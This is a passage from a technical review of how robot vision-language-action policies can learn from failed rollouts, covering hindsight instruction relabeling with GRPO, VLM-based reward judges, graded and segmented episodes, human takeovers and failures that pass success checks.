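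Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, calculate how many rollouts the robot needs, on average, to get one group with both successes and failures:

rollouts per usable group = G / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate | Chance that all eight fail | Rollouts per usable group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 8 |
| 10% | 43% | 14 |
| 1% | 92% | 104 |
| 0% | 100% | No usable groups |

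Plain GRPO therefore learns from a failure only when the same group of attempts includes a success. It discards all other failures, as a filter would, so a policy that never succeeds can't improve.

### How LfH relabels a group

In simulation, LfH works with groups of eight:

1. Run the policy eight times under the same instruction, and get the ordinary reward for each rollout from the simulator. On a real robot, a person gives this reward.
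2. If the group's mean reward is below 0.8, pick one of its failed rollouts at random.
3. Give a VLM the video from a fixed camera, the original instruction and a list of objects in the scene. It writes a command of fewer than 20 words that describes what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the gripper never visibly touched an object.
4. Have the same VLM score every rollout in the group against the new command. "Yes" counts as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.
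5. Update the policy on the original group and on the relabeled copy.

The VLM is Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model. For step 3, Xu and colleagues instruct it that the robot may have failed and that it should not copy the original instruction. They also have it check whether the fingers closed around an object and whether the object or its shadow moved. For step 4, they have it compare the first and last frames and answer "yes" only if the last frame shows the exact goal state.

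The last-frame rule matters for partly completed tasks. If the robot lifts a cup and drops it, the last frame shows the cup on the table, so the rollout should score 0 for "lift the cup". This keeps the policy from learning the drop as part of lifting, but it also wastes the successful lift.

All eight rollouts have to share one new instruction because GRPO only compares rewards within a group. Suppose the robot picked up the mug in five of the microwave group's rollouts, hovered in two, and ended one with its gripper blocking the view of the mug. The rewards for "pick up the mug" are five 1s, two 0s and one 0.5, with a mean of 0.69. The five successes get an advantage of about 0.7, the hovering rollouts −1.6 and the unclear one −0.4. The 0.5 for "unsure" therefore counts against a rollout when most of the group succeeded and in its favor when most failed.

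Scoring the whole group also reduces the effect of lucky outcomes. In the group of eight drops, the one that landed on the plate gets an advantage of 2.6 and the other seven get −0.4 each. If the drops differed only by luck, these updates cancel out on average.

The 0.8 threshold relabels even groups with six successes out of eight. Xu and colleagues got worse results with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1 (which relabels only groups with no successes), and with relabeling every group. Mixed groups may be useful because they contain both the intended behavior and a different one in the same scene. A rollout that closed the microwave gets a positive advantage under "close the microwave" and a negative one under "pick up the mug", which gives the policy a direct incentive to use the instruction.

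Two further rules limit the damage from bad labels. Xu and colleagues cap the loss from relabeled groups near the 85th percentile of its early values, so a few odd groups can't dominate training. They also keep the original reward if the new instruction matches the original, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This prevents the VLM from turning a failure into a success by repeating the original instruction. The rule wouldn't catch a paraphrase such as "shut the microwave door".

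### Correcting for the original instruction

The robot chose its actions under the original instruction, but the relabeled update changes how the policy responds to a different one. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight policy gradients*, derived the exact correction for this. Each reward gets a weight for how likely the policy was to take the preceding actions under the new instruction, relative to the original one. For a reward at the end of a rollout, this is

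weight = product over all steps of π(action | observation, new instruction) / π(action | observation, original instruction)

With this weight, the estimated update is right on average. But a product of hundreds of ratios can be tiny or enormous, and Rauber and colleagues found that learning with these weights was unstable, so they normalized them across rollouts.

For VLAs, the product of the per-step ratios shrinks to almost zero. Xu and colleagues found a median product of 1.9 × 10^-12, although the ratio for a single step was about 0.94. Multiplying 436 ratios of 0.94 together gives about the same number. A rollout with that weight has almost no effect on training.

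This median also shows that the strict rule from Eysenbach and colleagues would be impractical here. The rule keeps only episodes that are about equally likely under both commands, and at least half of these rollouts would fail it by a factor of hundreds of billions.

LfH instead uses the ratio for one step at a time. This keeps the weights reasonable but introduces some bias, because it corrects for the robot's choice of action but not for how the robot reached the state where it acted. For example, a robot told to close the microwave may drift toward the microwave before it grabs the mug. The policy then trains on "pick up the mug" from positions it would rarely reach if told to pick up the mug.

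GRPO also clips the ratio, to between 0.8 and 1.2 in the real-robot experiment. In ordinary GRPO, the ratio starts at 1 and changes only as the policy does, but in LfH it starts at the action's probability under the new instruction divided by its probability under the original. If an action has a positive advantage, the update stops raising its probability once the action is 20% more likely under the new instruction than it was under the original. The relabeled update therefore has most effect where the policy doesn't yet distinguish the two instructions, which seems right for a method meant to improve instruction following.

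### Fewer rollouts in simulation

On the microwave task, the starting policy never succeeded. Plain GRPO discarded almost every group and stayed at 0% success. LfH kept nearly 80% of the groups and reached 60%, although none of the new instructions that Xu and colleagues show from this test involve closing a microwave.

They suggest that the new labels help the policy separate the target instruction from irrelevant behavior. If the policy learns that grabbing the mug goes with the word "mug", it may grab it less often when the instruction is about the microwave. It would then try other movements more often, and once one of them closes the door, ordinary GRPO can reinforce that success.

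The main test used LIBERO-PRO tasks that keep familiar scenes but change the instructed object, action or goal. All methods started from the same π0.5 policy and trained for 40 steps with the same number of rollouts and four random seeds. LfH matched plain GRPO's final result in about 5 steps, while GRPO took nearly 30. Xu and colleagues describe this as roughly a fivefold improvement in sample efficiency. LfH trained on 70–80% of the groups, compared with 20–40% for GRPO. It also beat a version of GRPO that used Robometer's progress scores as rewards, and it helped two other VLAs, GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT.

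The main results are relative gains over the starting success rate, so small absolute changes look large when that rate is near zero. On the LIBERO-PRO Goal suite, LfH reached a 29.1% success rate after 20 steps, compared with 22.8% for plain GRPO. That is a useful improvement, but both policies still failed most of the time.

The fivefold figure also counts only rollouts. Each relabeled group needs up to nine VLM calls, one to write the instruction and eight to score it. These calls are worthwhile when robot time is the bottleneck, but less clearly so in simulation, where extra rollouts are easy to run.

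Xu and colleagues tried training longer on the same rollouts by making more updates per batch, both with GRPO and with PPO, a related method that uses a value function. The extra updates didn't help consistently, sometimes hurt, and never let either method match LfH. This makes sense for failed groups, where the update is zero and repeating it changes nothing.

The evidence that the benefit carries over to other suites is weak. Policies trained on LIBERO-PRO Object also attempted eight instructions from the Spatial suite, where the tasks and scenes were unfamiliar. LfH did better than GRPO on five, tied on two and did worse on one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

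### The robot that grasped the tape

For the real-robot test, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each of ten tasks with a Franka arm. They then trained it by trial and error to "put the green container into the bowl". It never succeeded at first. It often grasped a roll of tape regardless of the instruction.

Plain GRPO treats these rollouts only as failures. LfH relabeled them with instructions such as "pick up the tape", "lift the tape" and "move the tape to the bowl". The last is close to the target task because it also involves finding the bowl and carrying something to it.

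After 128 rollouts, LfH's success rate was about twice GRPO's. After 160, it was 56%, compared with 22% for GRPO. This is a large improvement for little robot time, since 160 rollouts of up to 30 seconds each take at most 80 minutes of robot motion. But each method was trained only once, and the first few successes can strongly affect how a run develops.

It's also unclear how new the task was. Xu and colleagues call it held out, but their list of the ten demonstrated tasks includes "put the green container in the bowl". If that entry is correct, the policy had seen 20 demonstrations of the task and still reached for the tape. In that case, LfH may have recovered a skill the policy had partly learned, which is easier than learning a new one. The comparison with GRPO is still fair, because both started from the same policy.

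A success rate doesn't show how the errors changed. The language-following rate that Wilcox and colleagues use would show whether the remaining failures were still tape grasps or mostly clumsy attempts at the container.

### Testing whether the words matter

LfH adds new sentences, replaces the rewards, and gives training signal to groups that had none. Xu and colleagues tested these changes separately.

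The clearest test shuffled the new instructions across groups, so a group could get an instruction written for a different one. Success fell from 94% to 0%. The instructions were still well-formed but no longer described the behavior they were attached to. The damage was far worse than in the LIBERO-Goal audit by Holk and colleagues, probably because shuffling makes nearly all of the relabeled data wrong, rather than about 30%.

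Three milder changes helped only a little:

- Paraphrasing the original instruction and keeping the original rewards. This can't help when all eight rollouts failed, because the rewards are still equal.
- Keeping the original instruction and having the VLM supply new rewards. If the VLM judges correctly, a group of complete failures still gets eight zeros, so any new signal comes from "unsure" answers and mistakes.
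- Giving random rewards. This creates nonzero advantages, but they have nothing to do with what the robot did.

Together with the shuffling test, these results are strong evidence that the benefit comes from pairing a true sentence with a score for that same sentence.

Performance also dropped when Xu and colleagues removed the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option from the VLM's prompt. Without "Nothing", the VLM has to report an achievement even when the robot only hovered. The object list is easy to get from a simulator, but on a real robot someone has to write it or another model has to detect the objects.

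### Why imitation failed here

LfH also outperformed Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), a method that imitates relabeled rollouts. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced HIR for language models. HIR replaces the instruction according to whether the answer was correct, so that a wrong answer becomes a good response to a different request. It then trains the model to reproduce the answer, with an extra loss that discourages giving the same answer to different instructions. On 12 reasoning tasks, HIR beat a method that imitates only correct answers by 32.6%.

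Xu and colleagues adapted HIR to LIBERO-PRO Goal. After 20 steps, its success rate was 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for plain GRPO and 29.1% for LfH. This result fits the theory of relabeled imitation and the experiments by Zhang and Stadie, where indiscriminate cloning often hurt performance.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because HIR as described trains only on relabeled rollouts, while LfH also learns from the original instruction and its true reward. Testing LfH without the original-instruction term would show how much of the gap comes from each difference.

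Imitating relabeled behavior can work when it is combined with good supervision. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) used their method, Φ-Nav, to train a simulated agent to follow directions through buildings. When the agent strays from the route, a VLM describes the path it actually took, and the agent learns to reproduce that path from the new description. An expert also supplies the correct action for the original instruction at every step. Φ-Nav improved on training without relabeling and needed fewer expert demonstrations to stay competitive. However, a detour is a better demonstration of its own description than a fumbled grasp, because walking a route takes little precision.

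### Ranking failures under the original instruction

Deng and colleagues get signal from all-failure groups without changing the instruction. Their reward is

reward = success + 0.2 × quality

where quality lies between 0 and 1, so every success still outranks every failure. In the main experiments, quality depends on the largest force the robot applied to any object other than the target. Two failures now get different rewards if one was rougher than the other. On four tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, this reached the same success rates as plain GRPO with up to 56% fewer rollouts.

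This works if careful attempts are also more likely to succeed. It is less suited to a policy that always goes for the wrong object. Grasping the tape applies force to a non-target object, while a motionless arm applies none, so the motionless arm could score best in a group of failures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like standard GRPO, needs a policy that sometimes succeeds, whereas LfH can start with one that never does, provided its failures contain something worth describing.

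### Repetitive failures and vague labels

If the robot grasps the tape in every rollout of a group, all of them score 1 for "pick up the tape", so their advantages are zero, just as when they all failed. The real-robot experiment uses groups of four, so a policy that grasps the tape 90% of the time would grasp it in all four rollouts in about 66% of groups. A more specific label such as "move the tape to the bowl" may still give the rollouts different scores.

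LfH therefore depends on variety in the failures. Xu and colleagues varied the random noise in the policy's actions during collection and found that both methods did best with a moderate amount, though LfH gained more from it. Too much noise made the rollouts less coherent. Variety probably also discourages the policy from ignoring the instruction, which is why CAST adds alternative tasks to each scene. When the same kitchen appears with "pick up the mug" and "push the bowl", a policy that ignores the words will get negative advantages under at least one instruction.

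Comparing rollouts within a group also partly protects against vague labels. "Move an object" is true of almost any rollout with contact, so a group in which every robot moved something gives no training signal. But the label still does harm in a group where half the robots hovered without touching anything, because it rewards moving any object.

### When one VLM both writes and scores

The VLM that writes the new instruction also decides which rollouts fulfilled it, so it may repeat a mistake. If it takes a sponge for a cup when writing "pick up the cup", it will probably do the same when scoring. The error is harmless if every rollout in the group moved the sponge, because the rewards are equal. But if some rollouts hovered instead, the policy learns that "cup" means the sponge.

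Xu and colleagues show one such hallucination. The robot should have put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the VLM wrote that it should pour the bottle's contents into the bowl. They say these cases are rare.

*FailBench* gives reasons for caution about VLM scores in general. The best of the 13 detectors it tested reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't fix this. They were weakest at judging physical contact, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on it. LfH's "Nothing" option depends on the same judgment, made from a single fixed camera's view. The Qwen3-VL models in the test had at most 8 billion parameters and scored 0.69 at best, so the much larger model in LfH may do better.

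Random errors would matter less than these numbers make it seem. If a judge accepts 77% of real successes and 23% of failures, successes still get higher rewards on average, so training still improves the policy, but more slowly. Systematic errors, however, don't average out. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a VLM giving full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and warns that over-rewarding failures can reinforce the wrong behavior.

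The judge may also become less reliable during training. In a controlled task with a tray, *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) found that a visual judge accepted fewer hovering failures as training progressed, but a larger share of those that remained. LfH is less exposed to this problem because it stops relabeling a group once most of its rollouts succeed. It also takes its reward for the original task from the simulator or a person, so the VLM's errors mainly affect the new instructions.

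Other hindsight methods divide the writing and scoring differently. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022) used a method called HEIR to relabel a simulated arm's attempts to touch colored objects. If the arm reached the blue cube instead of the green one, HEIR changed the instruction to "reach the blue cube". *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to the survival game Craftax, with a method called OIR.

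| Method | Writes the new instruction | Scores the behavior | How the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEIR | A rule in the simulator | The simulator | Value learning |
| OIR | A language model reading a text log | Similarity between vectors for the behavior and the instruction | Reinforcement learning |
| Φ-Nav | A VLM | CLIP | Imitation, weighted by the score |
| LfH | A VLM | The same VLM | GRPO |

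HEIR's labels are reliable because the simulator records which object the arm touched, but a real robot has no such record. Φ-Nav's separate scorer takes little compute and could catch a landmark that the VLM invented. However, it averages CLIP's vectors over all the frames and checks whether each landmark appears somewhere in the video, so it can't distinguish passing the sofa before the table from passing it after. The same kind of check would be weak for robot manipulation, where a video of a cup going into a bowl contains the same objects as one of a cup coming out.

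## Partly completed tasks: graded outcomes, segments and human takeovers

With a simple success flag, an episode in which a robot lifts a cup but drops it just short of the bowl is marked only as a failure. To keep the successful part, dataset builders can grade the episode, split it into segments, or have a person take over and finish the task. All three methods depend on someone judging the outcome correctly, which can be hard because some failures look like successes.

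### A middle label that earns no reward

The *Rollout then Recycle* dataset (November 2026) contains 3,118 rollouts of seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks, plus the 50 demonstrations per task that the policies learned from. An operator gave each rollout one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Rollouts | Reward on the last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | The robot achieved the goal cleanly | 724 (23.2%) | 1 |
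| Suboptimal | The robot achieved the goal with a poor finish | 106 (3.4%) | 0 |
| Failure | The robot did not achieve the goal | 2,288 (73.4%) | 0 |

"Suboptimal" therefore doesn't mean that the robot did only part of the task. If a robot folds a tea towel badly, the instruction to fold it still labels the episode correctly. But the episode gets the same reward as one in which the robot never touched the towel. An engineer who filters by reward will discard it, and reinforcement learning on that reward won't favor a sloppy fold over none.

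This matters most on the four tasks that produced all 106 suboptimal rollouts. On the tool insertion task, the robots achieved the goal in 97 of 300 rollouts, but only 54 of those receive a reward. An engineer can avoid the problem by using the three-way label instead, for example by giving suboptimal rollouts a reward of 0.5.

The labels don't distinguish partly completed attempts from the rest of the 2,288 failures. All 270 cable-clipping rollouts failed, though in some of them the robot may have had the cable almost in place.

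Episode length can also mislead a model. The dataset's developers cut successful and suboptimal rollouts at completion, but failures run until the operator stopped them. A network trained to recognize success from these videos could just learn that failures are long and end with an idle arm. The developers recommend training on clips of matched length.

### Half marks, or full marks for less

A grader could give the dropped-cup episode 0.5 for "put the cup in the bowl", or someone could extract the lift as a separate segment and give it full marks for "lift the cup". Both labels are accurate. The partial score keeps the original instruction and changes how much the policy should learn from the episode. The smaller task gives the policy a correct example of a new instruction, but no longer connects the lift with the bowl.

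A single partial score for the whole episode doesn't work well with cloning. In the example of 100 attempts at a cup, the robot holds the cup in 68 episodes, puts it in the bowl in 60 of those and drops it in the other 8. An ideal clone of those 68 episodes drops the cup 8/68, or about 12%, of the time. If each episode with a drop gets half the weight of a success, the clone still drops the cup 4/64, or about 6%, of the time. The half weight is credit for the lift, but it also trains the clone to imitate the drop. A score for each moment avoids this because it rises during the lift and falls at the drop.

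The same score can also mean different things. *τ0-VLA* (2026), which describes a robot model for long tasks, gives a sub-task 1 point if the robot completes it on the first attempt, and 0.5 if the robot needed a retry or reached certain partly completed states. It measures full success separately, and an episode with a retry can still count as a full success. The 0.5 score is reasonable for comparing policies but would make a poor training label, because an episode that receives it may or may not contain a complete demonstration of the sub-task.

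### Robometer: grading by comparison

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of models that score a robot's progress, notes that some output a percentage, while others output a probability of success or compare two videos.

For a successful demonstration, progress can simply be measured by elapsed time, so that frame t of T has progress t/T. This doesn't work for a failure, where the robot may be no closer to the goal at the end than at the start. *Robometer* avoids the problem by comparing episodes. Its developers only need to judge that a dropped cup is worse than a cup in the bowl, not whether to score it 0.3 or 0.5. In the Learning from Hindsight tests, Robometer's scores did less well than relabeling.

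The dataset contains about 1.06 million videos of people and 21 kinds of robot. About 140,000 come from sources that mix good and bad attempts, most of them simulated. A VLM check removed 45% of the trajectories from one of these sources, SOAR, because of problems such as wrong labels and impossible tasks.

Robometer trains on pairs of videos, which its developers build in three ways:

- Two attempts at the same instruction, one better than the other. The model learns to pick the better one. A failed attempt has no progress target.
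- Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The model learns to pick the matching video, and the other has a progress target of 0 throughout.
- A successful video, paired with a version that runs partly or wholly backward. The progress target falls as the video rewinds, which imitates a robot undoing its work.

The training loss is the sum of a preference loss for choosing between the videos, a progress loss and a loss for predicting success at each frame. Every video has eight frames during training, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

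The Robometer paper then removed parts of the training and tested each version on new videos from six robot setups. It measured how well the final scores ranked failed, suboptimal and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance.

| Training | Ranking score | Average gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed episodes | 0.54 | 0.24 |
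| The same, plus failed episodes | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Failed episodes clearly helped Robometer. It evaluates videos and doesn't output actions, so it can learn from a video of a robot dropping a cup without learning to repeat the mistake.

The full model chose correctly between two videos 97.6% of the time when they showed different tasks, and 82.5% of the time when they showed the same task done well and badly. The 97.6% is probably too high an estimate for wrong-object failures, because opening the wrong drawer looks much more like the instructed task than a typical video of some other task does. This similarity may explain why Luo and colleagues got a near-chance result when the robot opened the wrong drawer.

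Setting progress to 0 for every mismatched video also conflicts with partial credit. If the instruction is "put the cup in the bowl" and the video shows a robot picking up the cup, the target is 0, although the robot did the first half of the task.

When Robometer supplied the reward on a real arm, a policy's success at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. But specialized training doesn't always produce a better judge. *FailBench* compared VLMs on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The detectors that their developers had fine-tuned for robot failures all scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Five of these detectors could be compared with the models they were fine-tuned from, and all five were worse.

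### RoboReward: making failures out of successes

Large robot datasets contain few failures, so *RoboReward* creates failure examples from successful episodes. It keeps the video and changes the instruction, which is hindsight relabeling in reverse. For example, a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. The same video shows no success for the instruction "clean the pot on the stove", but partial progress for an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot moved the pepper.

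In RoboReward, a vision-language model (VLM) first describes the video in detail. A language model then proposes instructions for which the same video would count as a failure or a partial success, and a VLM check rejects examples with the wrong score. Scores run from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (perfect completion). RoboReward also cuts successful videos short to create attempts that stop partway.

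These examples would harm behavior cloning, since they are the same kind of mismatch that Holk and colleagues introduced to damage their policies. For a judge, they are correct examples of failure, and the pepper example also gets partial credit, which it would not get under Robometer's zero-progress rule.

The developers trained a 4-billion-parameter version of the model on different data and tested it. The figures are average errors on the five-point scale, so lower is better.

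| Training data | Whole benchmark | Natural policy rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rollouts and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

The artificial failures greatly reduced the overall error but made no difference on natural rollouts. Some of the overall gain was to be expected, because much of the benchmark consists of examples made in the same two ways, although people checked them. A shortened success also differs from most real failures, because the robot does everything right until the video stops.

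Even so, reinforcement learning on a real arm with rewards from the larger RoboReward model raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, success reached 75% and 90%.

The developers also found that, on three simulated tasks, policies learned nearly as fast from a model's progress scores as from the true outcomes, but much more slowly from a model's yes-or-no judgments.

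### Keeping credit for finished steps

A robot that drops a screw while building a model airplane loses its progress on the screw, but the wing it attached earlier is still in place. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, designed a reward model around this distinction. It receives a list of sub-tasks, picks the one the robot is working on, and estimates progress on it:

progress = (sub-tasks already finished + progress on the current one) / total sub-tasks

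If the robot is halfway through the seventh of nine sub-tasks, the score is 6.5/9. If it then drops the screw, the score falls to 6/9 and rises again as the robot retries. The formula assumes that finished steps stay finished, which would be wrong if the robot also knocked off the wing.

To create the training targets, annotators marked where each sub-task ended and where the robot worked badly or lost progress. This took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for assigning numerical scores directly. On 50 new tasks, Grana's typical error was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.227 for Robometer. The test used targets built by Grana's own rules, which probably favored Grana.

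Cao and colleagues then used the scores to weight actions in cloning, so that the policy learned more from actions that raised the score and less from those that lowered it. In one round, all 12 new training rollouts for each task had succeeded, so a success flag would have given them all the same label. Weighted cloning succeeded in 9 of 12 trials on the airplane and 8 of 12 on a toy car, compared with 6 and 5 for ordinary cloning. In an earlier round, weighted cloning succeeded 7 times on each task and ordinary cloning 5 times. Across all four comparisons, weighted cloning succeeded in 31 of 48 trials and ordinary cloning in 21. This suggests that grading helps even within successful episodes, but more trials are needed to confirm it.

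### Cutting an episode into smaller tasks

TREAD, the method in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, gives each part of a demonstration its own instruction. It uses a VLM in three steps:

1. From the original instruction and the first frame, write a plan of sub-tasks, such as "grasp the white mug" and "lift the white mug".
2. From the whole video and this plan, find when each sub-task starts and ends.
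3. Reword each instruction using details of the scene, such as an object's color or position.

In TREAD, having the VLM divide the video without a plan gave poor results. TREAD labeled 570 LIBERO demonstrations and trained two policies on the original episodes together with the segments.

On new combinations of scene and instruction, the π0-FAST policy's success at single-goal tasks rose from 28% to 34%. On two-goal tasks, the policy completed at least one goal in 82% of rollouts, up from 73%, but it never completed both. The policy trained only on whole episodes completed both in 7% of rollouts. This difference is small, but the short pieces may have taught the policy to stop after one goal. Tao and colleagues found the opposite in CoachSI, where replacing step commands with the overall task helped the robot continue.

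All of TREAD's training videos show completed tasks, so nobody has tested it on an episode that stops halfway. The main risk is in the first step, which bases the plan on what the robot should do. If a robot lifted a cup and dropped it beside the bowl, the plan would still include "place the cup in the bowl".

The second step could correct this. Its prompt describes the sub-tasks as "possible" and instructs the VLM to report the motions it observes, so the VLM could leave out the placement. But the prompt also says the video shows a robot performing the task, and in its printed example the VLM finds a time range for every planned step. The VLM could easily label the drop as the placement, which would teach the policy to drop the cup when told to put it in the bowl.

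That printed example also shows that the plan's wording carries over into the labels. The overall task is to put a mug on the left plate, but the plan mentions the right plate, and the final labels repeat "right". The task and the plan may describe the scene from different viewpoints, but if a plan names the cup and the robot takes the sponge, the same process could produce a precise-looking label that names the wrong object.

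TREAD would be safer to use on failed episodes if the VLM could answer "not completed" for any sub-task and a separate check then compared the end of each segment with its label. The segments that passed would be full successes at smaller tasks.

*HELP* (2026), which improves policies using their own rollouts, splits episodes into segments without creating new tasks. It classifies each segment as progress, recovery, idle time or actions that lead to failure, and trains only on progress and recovery. In the cup example, this would keep the approach and lift from the 8 drops and the approach from many of the 20 missed grasps. It would also restore some of the examples from the edge of the table that a success filter removes. It could still wrongly keep the sponge episodes if the classifying model fails to detect that the robot has the wrong object.

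### When a person takes over

A person can also turn a failing episode into a success by taking control. The original instruction then fits the final result, but the episode contains both the robot's error and the correction. *OopsieRecover* (2026), a method for learning from corrections, treats the steps just before the takeover as evidence of the failing behavior and the person's actions as the preferred way to continue. RECAP likewise marks corrections as positive, and π0.7's mistake field can distinguish bad segments from good ones.

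In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured what each part contributes. They ran a fine-tuned π0.5 policy on simulated tasks and collected 629 of its failures. Because it is often unclear when a failure began, an annotator marked the interval from the first moment it could have started to the moment it certainly had. For each training failure, the simulator restored 10 random moments from this interval, and an operator completed the task from each one.

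A value function learns from a reward of −1 at the end of the robot's failed prefix and +1 at the end of the person's recovery. Both segments keep the original instruction.

Li and colleagues trained several new policies, each starting from the policy that had failed and using the same number of updates. They tested the new policies from the middle of other failures and from normal starting positions.

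| Further training | Recovers from a failure | Succeeds from a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Recoveries and demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| Recoveries and failed prefixes, weighted by the value function | 53.5% | 19.7% |

Cloning the recoveries more than doubled the recovery rate, while the same amount of extra training on demonstrations did not improve it. But cloning the recoveries cut success from a normal start by two thirds. The operator moved more slowly than the original demonstrators, and the policy copied this pace, so part of the loss comes from rollouts that ran out of time. Of the policy's 61 successes from normal starts, 59 took more than 1.1 times the average length of a demonstration. The recoveries all had true labels, yet they changed how the policy carried out the same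 instruction. Mixing in demonstrations reversed part of the drop in success.

Adding the failed prefixes raised recovery by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. This isn't a good test of what failures can add, though. The weights should have made the policy copy recoveries more than the actions leading up to a failure, but they averaged 1.54 for recoveries and 5.63 for the failed prefixes. Recoveries still made up about 95% of the training samples because there were so many more of them. The same learner without any failures reached 48.9%, so the failures may have helped a little.

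The study covers one policy and one operator, with one training run per method. It still gives a good reason to include normal starts when testing any policy trained on corrections.

### Failures that look like successes

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studies episodes that the robot's own check marks as successful even though the task failed. A success filter keeps these episodes, so a cloned policy copies the failures.

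Bedi used two simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg. A script controlled the arms while Bedi varied the objects' position, angle and friction so that some attempts failed naturally. The robot's success check used only data from its joints. Bedi kept 500 episodes per task that passed this check, but in the simulator's records of the true outcomes, 238 of the cube episodes (47.6%) and 159 of the peg episodes (31.8%) were failures.

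These rates depend on how loose the check was and how much Bedi disturbed the scene, so they don't measure how common such errors are in real datasets. To test whether a second check can find the errors, Bedi trained one detector on joint velocities and another on the final camera image.

| Task | False successes caught from joint data | False successes caught from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97% | 99% |
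| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

The detectors also reject some real successes. At these rates, cleaning the 500 peg episodes with joint data would leave about 334, of which 17% would still be failures. Cleaning them with the image would leave about 348, of which 3% would be failures.

Both detectors would probably do worse on a real robot. The simulated joints had no sensor noise, and successes and failures differed in velocity by only about one part in a thousand, so Bedi treats the joint results as an upper limit. The image detector located the object by its color in a clean, computer-generated picture.

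A real camera may not have a clear view of the failure. In the tray task from *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, most of the hovering failures that remained after training happened with the object below the tray's rim, where the fixed camera showed the gap between the object and the tray less clearly.
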